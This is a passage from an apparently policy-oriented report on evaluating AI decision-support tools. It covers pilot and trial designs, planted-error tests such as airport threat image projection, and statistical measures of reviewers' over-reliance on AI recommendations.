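*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) examines the department's share of the trial more closely. About 70% of its 1,000 licences went to volunteers and about 30% to randomly selected staff. Comparing the two groups could have shown how far the volunteers' enthusiasm affected the results, but only 32% of participants returned a usable diary of their week with Copilot, and volunteers wrote 82% of the 300 diaries. The two groups were about equally satisfied, but only about 54 of the randomly selected staff returned a usable diary, and they may have been the more interested ones.

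For each task, participants recorded in a diary how long the work took with Copilot and estimated how long it would have taken without it. The evaluators counted the time spent as a loss if the person did not use Copilot's output or did the task only because they had Copilot. For example, 30 minutes spent making a picture that nobody needed counted as −30 minutes saved. This correction changed the average for image generation from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour.

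The evaluators also gave short test tasks to six people with Copilot and five without, and a colleague marked the results without knowing who had used it.

| Task | Diary: average hours saved, before and after correction | Test: average minutes and seconds, with and without Copilot | Test: accuracy out of 5, with and without Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 2.0, then 0.6 | 25:01 and 20:33 | 1.5 and 2.7 |
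| Presentations | 0.8, then 0 | 10:47 and 18:30 | 1.5 and 5 |
| Summarising research or reports | 1.6, then 0.8 | 12:37 and 41:34 | 4 and 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 0.2, then 0.2 | 07:30 and 07:43 | 4.3 and 4 |

The diaries suggested that Copilot saved time on data analysis, but in the test its users were slower and less accurate at it. They finished presentations sooner but made more mistakes. The Department for Business and Trade concluded that the test and the diaries showed similar trends, and that self-reporting had therefore probably introduced little bias. The test had two or three people in each group, which is too few to support that conclusion or to show that the diaries were wrong.

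Other evidence suggests that people misjudge the time AI saves them. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) cites a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. The study shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, though newer tools may well make developers faster.

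The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had improved productivity. It had not made this a key aim and collected little data on it, so productivity may have improved without the evaluation detecting it. Six colleagues without licences had noticed no improvement in the people who had them. Some users said they spent the saved time on more strategic work, and others went to training sessions or took a lunchtime walk. *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025), a short summary on the department's blog, lists the time savings but not the productivity finding. A manager who read only the summary could easily assume that the department was getting more done.

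The department had no data on participants from before the pilot, so it couldn't compare their work with and without the tool. Its evaluators planned to collect such data for Redbox, an AI tool that the government developed itself. Chivite-Matthews, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the evaluations role in measuring the impact of AI interventions*, describe a survey of Redbox users before and after they got access. The survey still relies on self-reports, but users describe their unaided work while they are still doing it.

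### Kentucky's judges

A much older example shows what a short evaluation can miss. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* examined more than one million criminal cases in Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges making bail decisions to consider a risk assessment, which predicted how likely a defendant was to miss court or be arrested again before trial.

Judges' bail decisions changed significantly, but the share of defendants they released before trial rose only a little. Both changes eroded as judges returned to their previous habits. A pilot confined to the first months would have overestimated the law's lasting effect, especially if it had measured the bail conditions judges set rather than how many people left jail.

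The study can't easily show why the judges went back. They may have stopped paying attention to the assessments, or concluded that their own judgement was better. The extra releases also came with more missed court dates and more crime before trial, so some judges may have had good reason to become more cautious. Unlike the claims handler, the judges did not come to rely more on the tool over time. Both kinds of drift can begin after a pilot has ended.

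### Trial designs and what each isolates

In *silent running*, the tool runs alongside normal work but staff do not see its output, so the organisation can measure its accuracy before it influences anyone. If staff record their own decisions during this period, the organisation also gets a lasting baseline of unaided decisions. It can then count the cases where the tool was wrong and staff were right, because over-reliance could later do harm in those cases.

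*Randomising by case* means randomly choosing, for each case, whether the reviewer sees the tool's output. This isolates the immediate effect of seeing the output, and differences in skill between reviewers largely cancel out because the same reviewers handle both kinds of case. But the result can mislead if using the tool changes how reviewers work without it. In an invented example, reviewers make the right decision in 70% of cases before the tool is introduced. Afterwards, they are right in 76% of cases with the tool and 64% without it. The trial would show a gain of 12 percentage points, although introducing the tool improved decisions by at most 6 points from the original 70%.

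*Randomising by person* gives the tool to some staff for all their cases and leaves the others without it. This isolates the effect of having the tool, including any changes in effort or habits that develop during the trial. In the example, the group without the tool would stay at 70% if nothing else changed, and the trial would find the true gain of 6 points. This design needs more people, because one unusually good reviewer can skew a whole group's results. The groups may also influence each other if they share an office.

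*Staggered introduction*, often called a stepped-wedge trial, gives the tool to whole sites at different times, in random order. For example, four hospitals might start three months apart.

| | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | Starts using tool | 3 months' use | 6 months' use | 9 months' use |
| Hospital B | No tool | Starts using tool | 3 months' use | 6 months' use |
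| Hospital C | No tool | No tool | Starts using tool | 3 months' use |
| Hospital D | No tool | No tool | No tool | Starts using tool |

In April, Hospitals A and B have the tool while C and D don't, so a bad flu season shouldn't be mistaken for an effect of the tool. The random order stops managers from starting with their most enthusiastic site. By October every hospital has the tool, so none is left as an unaided comparison, but staff at A have used it for nine months and staff at D have only just begun. Comparing the two shows what longer use does, because both have the same version at the same time of year. With only four hospitals, though, any difference may be because A has better staff than D.

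The US Veterans Health Administration's colonoscopy trial used the early part of this design by randomly choosing which facilities would get detection software first. Switching the software off later at some of those facilities could have provided more evidence about skill.

Switching the tool off for a period shows how staff now perform without it. Any change in their performance is hard to attribute to the tool without a comparison group that never had it, because skill can also change with time and practice. The test also requires enough staff and time to do the work unaided, or it will mostly measure the effects of having too few staff or too little time.

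The Copilot pilot included an unplanned switch-off when the licences ended. Some users, particularly people with disabilities, told the Department for Business and Trade that they found it hard to readjust. The department didn't measure whether their work got slower or worse. If it had timed the same tasks before the pilot, at the end of it and a month after the licences ended, it could have compared the difficulty users reported with their performance.

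*Follow-up after support ends* shows whether the results depended on the pilot's trainers and project team. The organisation withdraws this support but keeps the tool and continues measuring. It can withdraw support from randomly chosen sites first, to separate the effect of losing support from other changes over time. If results worsen at those sites but not at the others, the organisation should include the cost of permanent support when deciding on rollout.

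### How Google measured learned responses

Even in a long randomised trial, the immediate effect of a tool is hard to separate from the way months of use have changed people. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes this problem at Google, where researchers wanted to know whether people who saw poor search advertisements learned to ignore later ones, which they called *ads blindness*. These learned effects were small compared with the immediate effect of showing different advertisements, which also varied with the season and other changes to the system. The researchers found it basically impossible to correct for this variation with statistical modelling.

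The researchers randomly divided users into two groups and checked that the groups behaved alike under identical conditions. They then showed the groups different advertising for a long period, typically about three months, before showing both the same advertising again. Any difference in behaviour during this last stage had to come from what the users had experienced earlier.

The drawback is that results arrive only at the end. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore added another group that saw the new advertising for one day only, with different users drawn each day from a large pool that normally saw the old version. On any given day, the long-exposed and newly exposed users had identical advertising, so the researchers could follow learning as it happened. (They actually tracked browser cookies, which only roughly correspond to people.)

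The long-term results led Google to cut advertising on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. A short test might have suggested that more advertisements would bring more money. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) say in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the method could also measure what users learn outside advertising.

To adapt it to decision support, an organisation could randomly divide its reviewers and give one group the tool six months before the other. It would then test both groups on the same planted errors, meaning known wrong recommendations that it has inserted safely. In an invented trial, long-exposed staff catch 62% of the errors and newly exposed staff catch 78%. If the groups were randomised, the estimated effect of exposure is

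62% − 78% = −16 percentage points.

A simple before-and-after comparison could give a different answer. Suppose the long-exposed group caught 85% of planted errors in its first month and now catches 62%. A manager might blame the whole 23-point drop on growing complacency. But newly exposed staff now catch only 78%, 7 points less than the long-exposed group did when it was new. Those 7 points probably come from something that changed for everyone, such as a new version of the tool whose mistakes are harder to spot, while exposure accounts for the other 16.

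Without randomisation, the 16 points could just reflect who got the tool first. If the organisation had tested both groups before the trial and found the early group already 6 points worse, exposure would account for about 10 points. This estimate assumes that the 6-point gap would otherwise have stayed the same.

Newly exposed staff need enough training to use the tool properly, or they may miss errors because they don't understand the screen. The design also measures only the total effect of exposure, so the 16 points could include habituation, learned trust and lost skill. A break from the tool before the test might help to separate these.

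Google's data also give some idea of how much a short pilot could miss. Users' responses changed quickly at first and then levelled off, roughly following an exponential curve. If reviewers' checking followed such a curve with a time constant of eight weeks, the share of the eventual change visible after *t* weeks would be

1 − e^(−*t*/8).

A four-week pilot would show 39% of the change and a 12-week pilot 78%. If the eventual drop were 16 points, the shorter pilot would show only about 6 of them. Office staff may not adapt at this rate, or as smoothly as millions of people looking at advertisements. But measuring at several points in a trial can at least show whether the results have levelled off before the organisation decides.

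### Testing nurses with misleading AI

Even a long trial may contain too few errors to show what happens when the tool fails. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, tested this directly by showing good, mediocre and misleading predictions about past patients to 450 nursing students at Ohio State University, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses.

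Each participant reviewed ten intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. They worked under four conditions: without AI, with a predicted chance that the patient would need emergency care, with notes highlighting relevant data, and with both. The researchers counted performance as better when participants rated their concern higher for the emergencies and lower for the other patients.

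According to the researchers' account in AI Frontiers, participants performed 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Performance was measured by how well people separated emergencies from other cases, so it could fall by more than 100%. If unaided nurses rate emergencies 3 points higher than other cases on average, a fall of 100% means that nurses using AI rate both equally, and a fall of 120% means that they are more worried about the patients who are not in danger.

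Misleading AI predictions led nurses to misjudge some cases that people handled easily alone, where a hospital might have expected them to correct the AI. The notes didn't help much. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed explanatory data that pointed the other way.

An average can hide this danger. If 90% of a tool's predictions improve performance by 60% and 10% worsen it by 108% (the middle of each range), the average is still an improvement of about 43%. A hospital that looked only at the average would probably approve the tool without learning that nurses do worse than chance on one case in ten.

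The study is strong evidence that people can fail badly when AI misleads them, and it had 462 participants, far more than such tests usually have. It is weaker evidence about experienced nurses, since only 12 took part. Participants also judged past cases on a screen and couldn't examine the patient or ask a colleague. Ten cases are too few to show the effect of months of use. A hospital could measure that effect by repeating the test with staff who have had different amounts of exposure to the tool.

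### Cost, ethics and contamination

These designs cost more than a survey at the end of a pilot. Hohnhold and colleagues call long-term studies expensive and slow even for Google, which can test changes on a huge number of users. The Ohio State researchers say that testing people and AI together is also expensive and slow compared with automated tests of the AI alone. But organisations often introduce tools in stages anyway, and choosing the order at random adds little to the cost. Measuring the work before introducing the tool also costs less than trying to reconstruct a baseline later.

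Randomising whole sites needs more people than randomising individuals, because colleagues tend to resemble each other. With *m* staff at each site and a correlation of *r* between colleagues' results, the number of people needed rises by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*.

With 20 staff per site and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so a trial of 400 staff at 20 sites provides about as much information as one that randomises 205 staff individually.

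Assigning the tool by site may be worth the extra cost if the comparison group would otherwise be influenced by colleagues who use it. A reviewer without the tool might ask a colleague what it recommends, or copy the way the colleague now writes decisions. If this gives the comparison group 30% of the tool's effect, a true gain of 10 points will look like 7. The Department for Business and Trade found its non-users by asking licence holders to name a colleague in a similar role. This was a good way to find people who might notice changes in licence holders' work, but those changes may have affected some of them too.

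Withholding a tool from a comparison group of patients or claimants raises a serious ethical objection when there is already good evidence that the tool helps. Without that evidence, giving the tool to everyone exposes them all to an unknown risk, and a staggered introduction is often fairer because everyone eventually gets the tool if it works. The organisation should decide beforehand what results would make it stop the trial early.

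Switching off a tool that people depend on is harder to justify. A hospital could keep a second reader available during the unaided period, or use past cases so that no patient is affected. Staff who use a tool because of a disability could be exempt. Deliberately misleading recommendations should be limited to simulations like Ohio State's, unless a live system has a safeguard that reliably stops them before they can affect a real decision.

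## How to measure reliance and checking in a running system

Staff, cases and software keep changing after a trial ends, so an organisation also needs measurements it can repeat during ordinary use. A checklist takes the least effort. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) gives examples of items an auditor might tick: the reviewer knows that people tend to overtrust AI, has had adequate training and has a stop button. A reviewer could meet all three conditions and still approve every output. The paper contrasts checklists with tests of whether reviewers notice wrong outputs and override them correctly. Such tests take time to set up, so most organisations will begin with what their software already records.

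### What ordinary records can hide

Measurement usually starts with the override log, which shows whether the final decision matched the recommendation, but even this record can be wrong. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, a study of drug alerts, counted a repeat of the same prescription within 48 hours as an override, because many physicians changed an order when the alert appeared and then prescribed the same drug again. A log that recorded only their first response would have shown these physicians following the advice.

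Overrides may also result from a fault in the tool. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a hospital alert that told physicians to verify a patient's home medicines. The alert also appeared when physicians opened the task before the pharmacists had finished their part, and dismissing it was sensible in those cases. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) recommends examining the reasons for overrides and what happened to patients afterwards.

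Agreements are even harder to interpret. *Meaningful human involvement*, by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gives an example from recruitment. A hiring manager considers a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with one click because of a low automated score. A log would record both as human decisions.

Decision time can rule out a check but can't confirm one. If a claims file runs to 30 pages and the handler approves the recommendation after 20 seconds, the handler hasn't read the file. If approval takes ten minutes, the handler may have read it or been doing something else. Averages can also hide rushed approvals. A handler who spends one minute on each of nine claims and 31 minutes on the tenth averages four minutes per claim, which may be how long a full check takes.

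Software can also log which documents a reviewer opens. An unopened document is good evidence that the reviewer didn't look at it, but an opened one may have been hidden behind another window. Once staff learn that managers count openings, they can also open documents without reading them.

Written reasons are more informative, especially when they mention a fact that the recommendation left out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. But the fifty analysts who worked with a programming agent mostly justified their choices with the agent's own arguments, so a well-written reason doesn't show that the person reached it independently.

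Recording what happens after an override is also useful. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes analysing whether reviewers could alter outcomes. If supervisors reverse 40 of a reviewer's 50 overrides, the reviewer has either little authority or poor judgement, and someone has to read the cases to find out which.

### Overrides in the wrong places

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI that writes and tests software, proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. It argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. That is fair over a long enough period, but a machine that errs 1% of the time makes no errors in about 37% of batches of 100 cases. An override rate equal to the error rate is also weak evidence of careful checking, because a reviewer could match it by overriding cases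 at random.

Suppose each case has two possible decisions. The tool is wrong in *E* cases, the reviewer overrides *O* recommendations, and *H* of those overrides fall on cases where the tool was wrong. Each of these hits removes an error and every other override creates one, so the number of wrong final decisions is

*E* + *O* − 2*H*.

If a system makes 20 errors in 200 cases and reviewers override it 20 times, the error rate and the override rate are both 10%. But if only half of the overrides fall on errors, 20 decisions will still be wrong, as many as if nobody had reviewed the cases.

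Comparing the override rate with the error rate also requires an error rate that doesn't come from the reviewers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation. If an organisation counts as errors only what its reviewers reject, careless reviewing lowers both rates, so they could match perfectly even when most errors get through.

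### Measuring reliance from a first answer

To find out how advice changed decisions, an organisation needs each person's answer before seeing the advice, the advice, the final answer and the correct answer for every case. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) explains two rates that Schemmer and colleagues developed from these. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, among those where the person's first answer is wrong and the AI is right. *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which the person keeps their first answer, among cases where that answer is right and the AI is wrong. A perfect reviewer would score 1 on both.

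This example uses an invented sample of 200 cases. For simplicity, whenever the person and the AI agree, both are right and the person keeps the answer.

| Before the advice | Cases | Right final answer | Wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and AI agree | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Person wrong, AI right | 30 | 24 (switched) | 6 (held) |
| Person right, AI wrong | 20 | 8 (held) | 12 (switched) |

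Relative AI reliance is 24/30, or 0.80, and relative self-reliance is 8/20, or 0.40. These people make good use of correct advice but also follow most of the wrong advice.

This is hard to see in the usual figures. The final answer matches the AI's in 186 cases, or 93%. A perfect reviewer would match it in 180, or 90%, so the agreement rate looks close to ideal. Accuracy also looks good, rising from 85% before the advice to 91% after it. But the AI alone would have been right 90% of the time, so human review adds one percentage point. If people had kept their own correct answers in all 20 cases where the AI was wrong, final accuracy would have been 97%.

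The 150 agreements don't count towards either rate, since nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or already thought the same. Relative self-reliance therefore rests on only 20 of the 200 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.6. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) criticise both rates for using so few cases and propose measures that use the whole sample. Their automation bias measure compares the odds of giving way to wrong advice with the odds of resisting it. A value well above 1 is a warning, and in the example it is (12/188) ÷ (8/192), or about 1.5. However, the other 180 cases contain almost no information about how people respond to wrong advice, so the new measure is just as uncertain, with an interval from about 0.6 to 3.9.

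### Pathologists and the 25% line

*Stuck on Suggestions* reports an experiment that did record first answers. Twenty-eight pathology experts looked at 20 tissue images and estimated what percentage of the cells in each were tumour cells. Two weeks later they repeated the task on the same images with an AI's prediction on the screen. They did half of each round against a ten-second countdown. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test.

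The experts made 560 estimates with the AI. In 67 of them, they crossed the 25% line to agree with it. Twenty-nine of these switches corrected a mistake, and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The researchers report an automation bias rate of 7%, which is 38 divided by all 560 estimates. The rate at which experts abandoned a correct answer after wrong advice must be higher, because only some of the 560 cases combined a correct first answer with wrong advice. If there were 150 such cases, for example, the rate would be about 25%.

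A different denominator can make similar behaviour look far worse. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament injuries from MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI. If they erred in 15% of the cases they diagnosed with AI, automation bias would have caused errors in about 7% of those cases.

The pathologists gave way to the AI in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and in 19 of 280 without it. When they gave way under time pressure, their estimates were off by 28 percentage points on average, compared with 19 without the countdown, although the size of this difference is uncertain with only 19 cases in each condition. Their reliance, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. An organisation that counted only how often they gave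 way would have concluded that time pressure was harmless.

The AI's advice also brought estimates closer to the truth on average, even though it moved more of them to the wrong side of the 25% line than to the right side. The average error fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

Some of the 38 switches might have happened without the AI's advice. Experts vary a good deal on this task, and a pathologist who first says 23% may well say 27% two weeks later. No group repeated the task without the AI, so the experiment can't separate this ordinary inconsistency from automation bias. Asking for the first answer moments before showing the advice would reduce the problem, but people might then stick to what they had just said.

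### When the measures don't fit the work

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that research on clinical AI depends too much on measures like these. The measures assume that a clinician accepts or rejects a recommendation, but clinicians often adopt part of one. They also assume that the AI and the clinician are doing the same task. Taking a wrong AI diagnosis seriously would count as harmful, even though it might prompt a test that finds the real problem. A tool presented as a second opinion in a study may appear at work as a bedside alert, or only after the clinician has entered an order, when it is of no use.

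In the position paper *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman and colleagues criticize the measures but don't want to abandon them. Their objection is strongest for assistants that answer open questions and matters less for a claims handler who must pay or refuse a claim. The handler's reliance is still hard to measure, because the correct answer may arrive months later or never, and the handler normally sees the recommendation before forming a view.

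The insurer could ask for a first answer in a random 5% of cases. In an office that decides 1,000 claims a week, that gives 50 first answers. If one in ten of them is correct and is followed by wrong advice, collecting 100 such cases will take 20 weeks. Staff may also think harder in the cases where they have to give a first answer. Von Felten and colleagues also noticed that repeated use of an AI can influence the answers people give before they see its advice. A handler whose first answers have drifted towards the tool's will disagree with it less often, and the drift will look like independent agreement.

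Measures of *influence* don't require knowing the correct answer. Campagner and colleagues calculate how often people agree with the AI before and after seeing its advice, adjust both figures for agreement by chance, and subtract the first from the second. In the 200 invented cases, raw agreement rises from 75% to 93%. If half of all answers would agree by chance, the adjusted figures are 0.50 and 0.86, and the influence index is 0.36.

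They applied the index to earlier experiments on past medical cases. Radiologists reading knee scans ended up agreeing with the AI 71% of the time, and orthopaedic doctors looking for spinal fractures 72%. The agreement rates are almost identical, but the index was zero for the radiologists and 0.27 for the orthopaedic doctors. The radiologists had hardly changed their minds at all. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they were much more likely to keep their answer than to switch, which is a sign of disuse that the agreement rate hid. (The fracture study had only seven doctors and 12 images, so its figure is a rough one.)

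The index still needs a first answer, and it can't distinguish good influence from bad. The experiment with the fifty analysts didn't need a first answer or a known correct answer, because a coin flip decided which option the agent favoured. An organisation could use this method only where both options are acceptable, as with two equally good wordings of a letter.

### Fictional guns and real bags

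Planted errors solve both of the claims office's problems. The organisation knows the right answer because it created the error, and the reviewer doesn't have to give a first answer.

Airport security has used the method for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing scanners that randomly displayed fictional weapons to make staff more diligent. The technique, *threat image projection*, adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without the added image, in case it also contains a real weapon.

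Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners at one European airport took over four years. The system added a fictional threat to 2.9% of images, and the screeners knew it was monitoring them. The researchers compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. This is good evidence that planted errors can identify who checks well. They are less reliable for measuring what share of real errors people catch, because screeners caught a larger share of the fictional threats than of the real items.

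Poor realism may explain part of that difference. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and only 8% for bags. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), by the same researchers, found that threats lying at an odd angle to everything else were easier to spot, but estimated that without them the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

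### Planting errors in decision support

A claims office could adapt the method by having senior staff choose a claim and agree on the correct decision in advance. The software then shows the handler a wrong recommendation and records the response, but holds back any payment or letter. As soon as the handler decides, the software reveals the test, shows the real recommendation and asks for a new decision. If the software fails partway through, the claim must stay on hold. A study of permission prompts similarly made sure that its dangerous commands could not run. When even a short delay could hurt someone, it is safer to use past cases or a simulation.

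*Human review*, from the UK regulator ICO, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one option organisations could consider to ensure that reviewers' input is meaningful.

The planted errors should resemble the tool's real mistakes in kind and difficulty. Nearly everyone will catch an absurd error, such as a £9 million payout for a broken window. The best source is a collection of the tool's own past errors, which the office should refresh so that staff don't learn to recognise them. At the European airport, the catch rate rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise came from better screening and how much from familiarity with the images.

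The collection should also include omissions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that a lawyer can check a false citation in an AI's draft against the record, but nothing in the draft points to a relevant case it left out. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and tested several AI reviewers on them. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them deletions. Human reviewers may differ, but they face the same difficulty of noticing something that isn't there. In the claims office, a planted omission could be a suspicious claim deliberately left unflagged.

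Choosing how often to plant errors involves a compromise. Airports typically add fictional threats to between 1% and 4% of images. People are more likely to miss things that seldom appear, so planting errors makes reviewers more alert as well as testing them, and the catch rate would probably fall if the tests stopped. If planted errors greatly outnumber real ones, the results will also overstate how well reviewers catch real errors. Schwaninger has warned that screeners may also assume a bag is safe once the system has told them it contains no fictional threat.

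Staff should know that the tests exist but not when they will occur. Secret tests would capture more natural behaviour, but if staff found out, they might suspect that every odd recommendation was a test. Knowing about the tests makes people somewhat more careful, but if that effect stays the same from year to year, the organisation can still compare results over time. How managers use the scores matters more. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, which gives screeners a reason to look for signs of a test instead of for threats.

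A catch rate also needs a false-alarm rate beside it, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out the problem in the terms of signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell good cases from bad ones from a general readiness to object. One standard measure of that ability is

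*d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A reviewer who catches 75% of wrong recommendations and rejects 5% of correct ones has a *d*′ of 2.3. A reviewer who catches 85% but rejects 20% of correct ones has a *d*′ of 1.9. The second catches more errors but is worse at telling them apart from good advice.

### How many planted errors are enough

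If a team catches 45 of 60 planted errors, its catch rate is 75%. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 60),

or about 11 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 86%. That is precise enough to show that the team misses a good many errors but not to detect a modest decline.

To compare two periods with catch rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, whose average is *p̄*, the number of planted errors needed in each period is

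[1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real decline. Detecting a fall from 80% to 65% takes about 138 planted errors per period, and detecting a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 1,100. The formula treats every response as independent, so an office where a few reviewers handle most of the tests will need more.

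An office that decides 400 claims a day and plants errors in 1% of them will plant 138 errors in about seven weeks. One handler who decides 40 claims a day will need 150 working days to receive 60 of them. Individual scores therefore take a long time to collect, and acting on them too soon would be unfair. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005) recommended pooling results for this reason.

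Buser and colleagues measured how the *reliability* of screeners' scores depends on the number of tests. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck. In the first half-year, 93 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Decisions with consequences for a person, such as compulsory retraining, need at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9, which took 159 and 357 tests respectively. By the last half-year, those levels took 324 and 728 tests, because the average catch rate had passed 90% and the remaining differences between screeners were small. An organisation whose reviewers catch nearly all its planted errors should plant harder ones before concluding that they check well.

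### Testing people without the tool

A reviewer who misses a planted error might have missed the same problem without the tool, so the miss alone doesn't prove over-reliance. If reviewers miss 25% of planted errors and get 20% of equivalent cases wrong when they see no recommendation, the tool accounts for only 5 of the 25 percentage points. An organisation needs to test reviewers regularly without the tool to measure this difference, and the same tests can reveal deskilling.

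Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose tracking unaided performance as a rate of change:

(later score − earlier score) / time between tests.

If staff get 82% of cases right in January and 76% in July, their accuracy has fallen by an average of one percentage point a month. Di Santi and Florida have tried this measure only in a computer simulation, so no workplace data yet support a particular rate as a warning level.

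A fall of 6 points may also be chance. With 100 test cases each time, the margin of error on the difference is about 11 points. If 20 staff each do 50 cases, it shrinks to about 4 points, and using the same staff both times should reduce it a little further. The two sets of cases must be equally hard, so both are best drawn at random from one pool of past cases, with half the staff starting on each set. As with the switch-off trials, staff need enough time for the work, and showing that the tool caused a decline requires a comparison group.

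### Second reviews and outcomes

A planted error tests how reviewers respond to the kinds of problems the organisation has thought of. To find other problems, the organisation needs someone to redo a random sample of real cases without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first decision.

The sample must include cases where the person agreed with the software. Many organisations look mainly at overrides, because a disagreement seems to need explaining. In the invented 200 cases, people overrode the software 14 times, and 18 final decisions were wrong. Six of those wrong decisions were overrides. In the other 12, the person accepted wrong advice, so an audit of overrides alone would miss two-thirds of the errors.

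Second reviewers make mistakes too. If they are wrong in 5% of cases, even a perfect first reviewer will appear to be wrong in about 5%. A third person can settle the disagreements, but that won't reveal cases where both reviewers made the same mistake. Such shared mistakes are more likely if the reviewers trained together or have both used the tool for years.

To check whether the tool is aimed at the right goal, the organisation has to compare outcomes with the proxy. None of these tests can show this, because the reviewers may judge cases by the same proxy. A rehabilitation insurer, for example, could track readmissions as well as length of stay. Suppose the average stay falls from 20 days to 17 while readmissions rise from 15% to 18%. With 1,000 patients in each period, the margin of error on the rise is about 3.3 percentage points, so the rise could be due to chance. Managers would see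 the shorter stays at once but would need data from more patients before they could be confident that readmissions had increased.

Many outcomes can also be seen only when the decision goes one way. An employer learns how well the people it hired perform but not how those it rejected would have performed, so a recruitment tool that turns away excellent applicants can look accurate for years. The employer could find some of the good applicants the tool misses by interviewing a small random sample of low scorers, using interviewers who don't know the scores. Insurers could likewise re-examine a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

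Each measurement suits some failures better than others, as the table shows.

| Failure | Signals in ordinary records | Best test | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role change | Very short reviews; reasons that repeat the tool's wording | First answers in a random sample of cases | First answers may already have drifted towards the tool's |
| Over-reliance | Agreement higher than the tool's accuracy | Planted errors, compared with unaided results | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
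| Narrow metrics | Proxy improves while complaints or successful appeals rise | Outcome follow-up that includes rejected cases | Outcomes that are rare, late or unrecorded |
| Habituation | Response to similar prompts weakens, then recovers after a break | Planted errors for staff with different amounts of exposure | Reviewers who checked little from the start |
| Deskilling | Slower or worse work during outages | Repeated unaided tests with a comparison group | Low effort can look like lost skill |
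| Disuse | Low use; alerts dismissed within seconds | Relative AI reliance; second review of overrides | Cases where staff never opened the tool |

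## What reduces these failures, and what the law requires

The right remedy depends on which failure an organisation has found. A claims handler who no longer forms a view of each claim needs different help from one who has grown used to the prompts, and neither remedy will help much if the insurer is pursuing the wrong outcome. Researchers have tested some remedies in experiments, while others are supported mainly by argument.

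### Answering before seeing the advice

A tool can have people enter their own answer before it shows the AI's. This is one kind of *cognitive forcing*, or design that makes people think about the case at the moment of decision. Other kinds show the AI's advice only on request or after a delay. These designs address role change and over-reliance, since people who have formed a view can compare it with the AI's.

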